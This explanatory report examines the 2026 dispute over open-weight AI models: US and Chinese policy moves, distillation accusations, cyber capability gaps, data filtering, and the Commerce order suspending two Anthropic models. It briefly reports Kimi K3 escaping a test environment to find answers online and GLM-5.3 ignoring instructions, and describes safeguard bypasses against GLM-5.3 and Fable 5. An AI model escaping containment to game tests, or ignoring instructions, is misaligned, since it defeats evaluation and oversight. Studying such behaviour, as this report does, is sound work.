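Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left the government, and Kimi K3 gave advocates of restrictions a new argument. The president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

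The Entity List was poorly suited to this purpose because it restricts what Americans send to a foreign company, not what they download from one. Z.ai was already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) later noted, and Americans could still download its models, even though Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. A listing might still deter cautious companies, or prevent them from working closely with the developer.

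A ban on cloud hosting would probably have more effect. The largest open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so most businesses have to rent it. But criminals could rent computers abroad, or use a smaller model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

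David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, saw the plans as a threat to competition. He wrote that the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to get rid of their open competitors.

### Did Moonshot copy an Anthropic model?

In the week after Kimi K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, meaning that it had trained its own model on their outputs. The administration named Anthropic's Fable as one of those models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that Kratsios called ordinary distillation a vital part of open innovation but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" intended to steal technology. This distinction gave the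 administration a way to act against Chinese companies while still supporting open models.

Moonshot denied the accusation and attributed Kimi K3's abilities to its own innovations. Nathan Lambert, who had built open models, thought that Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing, given the timing. The US government had also ordered Fable 5 off the market for part of June. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball now worked for OpenAI, which would have benefited if customers saw Kimi K3 as stolen.

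China's Commerce Ministry said the accusation lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Like Lambert, it pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but gave no evidence.

The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in November that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. This supports the general charge of distillation, but it does not show that Kimi K3 was a copy of Fable 5, because Moonshot could have distilled earlier American models and learned little or nothing from Fable 5.

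How much Chinese models depended on distillation matters for policy. If they depended on it heavily, stopping it would widen the American lead and leave users with weaker open models. If they didn't, sanctions would deprive American companies of useful models without slowing China much. Just Security argued that a company that says its intellectual property was stolen should go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. That would have required Anthropic to prove its case, while the administration could impose sanctions without a trial.

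### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* with 25 signatories. An August version had more than 200, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign. The letter defended open weights in general and never mentioned China, though news reports treated it as a protest against a ban on Chinese models.

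Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter and also opposed a ban, which he called protectionist. But he ranked the dangers differently from many people who worry about open models. His main fear, ahead of misuse and misalignment, was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build the strongest models. He supported chip controls for the same reason.

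This ranking explains much of his opposition to a ban. He argued that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services, and that barring American companies from using Kimi K3 would not stop that. A ban would not prevent much misuse either, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a strong argument against restricting businesses' use of models, but it doesn't settle whether developers should be free to publish every model.

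The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because a breach or hidden fault in one model would harm many organisations at once. Amodei accepted that open weights gave customers more control and strengthened competition for at least some uses, but he did not address the risk of single points of failure. The US government had just provided an example of that risk in June, when it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

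The sharpest disagreement was over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

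Both could be right, because the signatories were discussing cyberattacks and Amodei's example was biological. A software company can release a fix within days, although many customers may be slow to install it, but nobody can repair people's immune systems that quickly. One general-purpose model may help with both kinds of attack, so a developer can't release it only for the use where defenders have the advantage. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model before release might help, and Amodei mentioned new training methods that could make open models safer.

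The two sides were closer on distillation. The signatories called it a normal technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. Amodei agreed about the measures, but stressed that industrial-scale distillation lets Chinese developers partly evade chip controls and come within a few months of the American frontier. Neither side specified the measures in detail. Sanctions against Moonshot alone, for example, would be targeted in one sense but could still cut American companies off from its future models. Just Security suspected that Anthropic's approach would end with officials approving Western open models and banning Chinese ones on unproven allegations.

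Amodei wanted governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories also supported testing, but wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warned against premature restrictions. Amodei's position is stronger if "demonstrated" means that the harm has already happened, since by then nobody could recall the weights. But if the word includes dangers shown in a laboratory, the two positions are compatible.

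As with SB 1047 and the EU's Code of Practice, the same test could still be harder for an open model to pass than for an equally capable closed one, so it would matter a great deal who set the standard. Amodei also acknowledged that testing would work only if it were global, which meant China would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

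### What the companies stood to gain

Forlini (2026) explained in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so companies running open models could become more important customers for Nvidia. Replit, which signed the letter, builds its programming tools on other companies' models, and its president welcomed the price pressure from Chinese developers. DoorDash, the food delivery company, signed the August version of the letter and was using Chinese models.

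Anthropic's position also suited its business, because Kimi K3 competed with its closed models at a lower price. Amodei supported chip controls and action against distillation, which would mainly burden Chinese competitors, but he also supported compulsory testing, which would burden Anthropic too.

OpenAI's position was less clear. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security. But OpenAI later signed the letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suggested that OpenAI may have feared giving officials the power to decide which models companies could offer.

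Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. The newspaper's account may still be accurate, because a company can lobby against particular Chinese developers without wanting to ban all open models. The newspaper relied on current and former officials in government and industry. The Decoder noted that the newspaper was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the paper that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what would happen to safety or innovation if one side lost, but it doesn't show which arguments are wrong, since companies often make valid points that also suit their business.

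### The retreat and the House report

After the outcry, the administration dropped its plans for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive. Industry officials had not expected tough measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September anyway. It is therefore hard to know how much the decision was due to the letter and how much to the administration's wish to avoid a quarrel before the summit.

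Two US House committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April, three months before Kimi K3 appeared. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the programming tool Cursor. They also considered whether American companies had to choose between expensive, closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

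The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported some of what the companies had told them. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one version helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

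The chairmen compared these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear that replacing AI models will be harder, because companies can modify them, rename them and build them into other products until nobody knows where the models came from.

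The comparison with Huawei has limits. A developer can't switch off or raise the price of weights that a customer has already downloaded. Running a model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, much less than the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment. Hidden behaviour in a model would be a more serious problem, because it would remain even if the model ran on an American server.

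Dependence on future models is also a concern. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. A company that built its products around Qwen could keep its old copy but might have to pay for the next version or go without it.

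The report made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, requiring an inventory of the AI components in a product, and building American open-weight alternatives, Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen did not call for a general ban. Building American alternatives would preserve most of the benefits of openness and reduce dependence on China, but it would do little about misuse, since an American open model is just as hard to monitor.

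Chinese experts had dismissed the inquiry in August as political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). (The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has an interest in the spread of Chinese models.)

### China's own controls

Beijing was reconsidering open weights before Washington revived its plans. China's Commerce Ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options ranged from a simple registration requirement to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*.

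Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a promise to keep Chinese models open. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) pointed out that Xi had also called for security, controllability and measures against loss of control. Webster thought the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

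China had good reasons to let its companies publish model weights. Open models won users abroad and put pressure on American developers' prices. They also partly made up for China's chip shortage, since a company that publishes its weights doesn't need the computing power to serve every user itself. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes support for open weights as a hedge against American chip controls.

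Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would make Beijing change course, because the state already monitors the internet closely enough to trace most attempts to organise against it. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seemed more likely to do so, since Chinese banks and power grids, like American ones, are exposed to misuse of Chinese open models.

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

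The proposed bans cover the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence or core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities would require a licence. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reported that the draft also covers leading general-purpose models.

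The ministry's explanation, which Xie and Huang (2026) reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* for the state news agency Xinhua, shows how the rules would treat different ways of offering a restricted model abroad:

| How a company offers the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| The company publishes it as open source | Near-automatic licence |
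| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Eligible for a near-automatic licence |
| The company installs it on other computers abroad | Needs an export licence |

The ministry said the controls were meant to address misuse and loss of control, and were not aimed at any country. But a near-automatic licence for publishing weights would do little to prevent misuse, because anyone could download the model afterwards. The draft's exemption for published technology resembles the one in Biden's Diffusion Rule and has the same weakness.

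In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri read the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. The near-automatic licences suggest it does not want to do so yet. However, under a licensing system, officials would know about releases in advance and could more easily refuse permission later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download when the draft appeared.

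If Beijing started refusing licences, fewer people could misuse the best Chinese models, but American companies would have fewer alternatives to the leading closed developers. Chinese controls could therefore have much the same effect on the American market as the ban Washington abandoned. The Chinese government would also gain more power over its own developers and the foreign companies that depend on them.

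### Where the dispute stands

As of early December 2026, American companies could still use Chinese open-weight models. The administration had neither adopted the general restrictions it considered in July nor decided whether to punish Chinese developers for distillation. The House chairmen's recommendations have no legal force, and both men will lose their chairmanships in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

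Companies in China have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including technology they license for use abroad. Public comments on the draft catalogue closed on 15 November, but the ministries had not yet put a final version into force. Compulsory testing of open and closed models remained a proposal by Amodei, and the two governments had not agreed on who would do it.

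## How dangerous, and how useful, have open weights proved?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, and in simulations they can now carry out parts of a complex cyberattack on their own. There is still no public record of anyone using an open-weight model to cause a catastrophe. Open models have made capable AI cheaper and harder to take away from its users, but they have had much less effect on who can build it.

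### How far behind are they?

The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for an expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were four months older.

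AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. Together these results put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it had few such simulations. The simulations also had no active defenders, so a real, well-protected company would be harder to attack.

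Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Raschka measured general ability instead in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

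Two other estimates help explain the disagreement. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averaged the gap in general ability since January. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model with older American ones.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
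| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

How well an open model hacks depends on what its developer trained it to do. Epoch AI's figures might suggest that open models are especially weak at hacking, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when Moonshot published its weights in July, yet it scored 32.2% on a British and American hacking test on which the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

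The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results from 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may have raised open models' scores more than closed models' scores.

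The gap also grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use. The leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best models in existence is probably larger.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. In 2024, commenters told NTIA to expect between six months and two years of warning. Current estimates for hacking capabilities are around six months or less.

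Open models can become more dangerous even when they stay equally far behind closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen. Open models then began to catch up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Moonshot model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. The gap had stayed about the same since July, but the models anyone could download had become much more capable.

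### The release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had trained the model specifically to find them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security firms could use the model while Z.ai tested and strengthened its protections. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

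Baptista and Chen report that the protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the refusal training is built into the weights that people download.

In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

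Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it chose the test on which its own product did better. But what GLM-5.3 can do without safeguards matters more than how its safeguards compare, because a determined attacker can train an open model's refusals away. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*).

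Testers with no competing model to sell also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. Twelve days before Anthropic published, CAISI judged it the most capable open model for cyberattacks. The security firm Irregular ran 13 simulations of complex attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three at least once but never completed the other ten. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

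*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic experiment, in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker could use them to steal files from anyone who visited a malicious website in one of those releases.

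This weakens the argument some defenders of open weights made in July that wide access favours defence in cybersecurity. Fixing a flaw quickly may not help if attackers can find it from the published fix. Browser makers can deliver fixes sooner, but many other organisations take weeks to install an update.

Nathan Lambert thought the warnings about GLM-5.3 were exaggerated. About a month after Z.ai released the weights, he argued that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence of any change. If he was right, people who had predicted that Mythos Preview would cause a disaster in the wrong hands were mistaken.

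"Black October" then brought a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, along with more reports of hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the original argument but was now nervous about it. Lambert pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to set up the website and get people to visit it.

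Lambert is right that the evidence so far counts against predictions of immediate chaos. It counts much less against a gradual rise in attacks, since criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims often take months to discover a break-in. Nobody has shown how much of Black October was due to open models. Many of the disclosures may have come from defenders who used AI to find flaws before attackers did.

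### What misuse has anyone documented?

Few documented cyberattacks clearly depended on an open model. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. But an agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed one, so the report does not establish that the attackers used open weights. The best-documented harm is still the one NTIA identified in 2024, sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

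Few attacks are known partly because nobody can monitor a hacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that this privacy could transform cybercrime by letting criminals direct whole teams of hacking agents without any AI company watching. This is a forecast, but also a good reason not to treat the small number of known attacks as proof of safety.

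The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

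This result is reassuring only about novices using the models of mid-2025. Even for them, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, because so few people in either group succeeded. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial did not test trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. It also did not compare open models with closed ones, so it doesn't measure the marginal risk of publishing weights.

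The safety organisation SaferAI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on risky hacking and biology tasks and found that it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind leading closed models in both fields.

Some open models have also misbehaved without anyone asking them to. Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look for a test's answers online, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's closed models had done something worse at Hugging Face, so these cases don't show that open models are more prone to misalignment. But OpenAI could restrict its models afterward, while Moonshot could not recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

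### Can developers remove the dangerous abilities?

If refusals are easy to train away, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with small language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Removing text relevant to biological threats from the training data did no noticeable harm to the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with earlier kinds of safeguard.

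The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. An attacker could give such a model the missing papers or let it search for them online, though a novice might not know which papers to look for.

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5%.

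Moonshot's filtering reduced the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement that the unfiltered model had made. AISI found the filtered model comparable to Claude Mythos 5.

The cuts may have achieved so little because they came late. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much further training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) explains, so Moonshot probably did not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Hacking is also hard to separate from ordinary programming, because a model that can find bugs to fix can often find bugs to exploit. Methods for making a pathogen more dangerous have much less to do with everyday work, so filtering is probably more promising for biology.

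Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. But this also means Moonshot's restraint does little to hinder attackers, who can download DeepSeek's model instead.

Developers can also test the worst case before they publish a model's weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. This test is much more informative than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, although outsiders may later find better ways to train the model.

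Another option is staged release, in which a developer gives trusted users access first and publishes the weights later. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before publishing its weights. Delays this short let security firms fix some flaws, but most hospitals and power companies need longer to install the fixes.

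Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start by keeping Mythos Preview closed. From April it let selected organisations use the model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 four to five months later. So far, defenders have gained much more time from closed models' lead over open ones than from staged releases of open models. The drawback is that Anthropic decided which defenders could take part.

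### What have users gained?

Z.ai argues that open models give smaller security teams and volunteer programmers the tools that closed developers reserve for chosen partners. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai published this count on the day it announced GLM-5.3, so it had a product to promote. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is better evidence, because Hugging Face had tried the closed alternatives, which refused.

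Open-weight models can be much cheaper to run than closed ones, which helps attackers as well as businesses. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. On short tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, almost 45 times as much.

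It is uncertain how much of this is due to openness. The open models were several months newer, and AI tends to get cheaper with time whether or not anyone publishes the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI might have charged more without open competitors, but the prices alone cannot show that.

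Some businesses, such as Airbnb, already rely on open models for routine work like summarising support cases. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, while closed models continue to make higher-value tasks possible.

Safety researchers benefit too. AISI needs downloadable weights for some of its work, including some by its Model Transparency team. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments required control over a model's training, which would have been impossible through a chatbot. There is no good estimate of how much safer this research has made AI, so the benefit is hard to weigh against the risk of misuse.

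### Do open weights spread power?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The argument is strongest for people who have already downloaded a model, since nobody can take it away.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,500 gigabytes of memory. Running the model would take about 47 high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each just to hold the weights, plus the memory it needs while it works.

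GLM-5.3 is much smaller, with 320 billion parameters. By the same calculation it needs 160 gigabytes, or five such cards, which a small company or a criminal gang can afford. The open model that has caused the most alarm about hacking is therefore far easier to run privately than the one that leads in general ability.

Most businesses that use open-weight models rent the hardware rather than buy it. They can move the same model to a competing host if theirs raises its prices, which gives them more bargaining power than a closed developer's customers. But the hosts need chips, and five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Publishing weights therefore moves some power from the companies that develop models to the companies that own computers, though several of the largest companies do both.

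A government without its own data centre would also have to rent computers to run an open model, quite possibly from American companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. These figures count where the chips are, not who owns them.

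Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. This is valuable for someone who wants a private assistant, but it offers little protection against a company or government that uses a one-year lead to gain power over others.

Open weights have done least to spread the ability to build the strongest models. In early December 2026, the best American open model was Ergo, which was about six months behind the closed frontier. Its developer, Amazon, is one of the five companies that own most of the computing power. Several Chinese companies publish stronger open models, so the field is more varied than it would be if everyone kept their weights private. But Interconnects describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated", despite the large number of developers.

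According to a forecast in Interconnects, the long-term position of open models will depend more on economics than on technical ability, because companies need revenue to pay for the next round of training. A developer that gives its weights away lets other companies earn money from hosting them.

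## What happened when Washington restricted access to two closed models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later. Meanwhile the administration was designing a voluntary system for reviewing closed models before release. Critics soon said this system amounted to licensing.

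### The order and Anthropic's objection

Fable 5 was a weaker version of Mythos 5, but it was briefly the most powerful AI model widely available to consumers, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

The government acted because it believed someone had found a way around those safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon's warning is more credible because it stood to lose money if Anthropic's sales suffered, although Amazon also develops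 competing models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a very different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic said that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick. It had tried to ensure that any bypass would either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help it catch attackers. It warned that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, frontier developers would have to stop releasing new models.

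This was an argument from marginal risk, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to make it. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is persuasive if the bypass unlocked only what Anthropic saw, but irrelevant if it could have unlocked much more of the model's hacking ability. Commerce did not publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell which was true.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person.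 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened the company with civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported.

The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. If an American company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer who is in Seattle on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The order therefore barred some of Anthropic's employees from the models, possibly including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

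It is much less clear that someone who asks a model a question has received any technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous answers and all use of it:

| What Commerce might control | Who would be affected | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign employees | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
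| Dangerous answers | Foreign users seeking help with, say, a cyberattack | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because export controls have not traditionally covered software used online |

Commerce chose the broadest of these. But BIS had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside the controls if the user did not receive the underlying technology. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that these opinions were still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the agency lacked that power. The bill was still pending in June.

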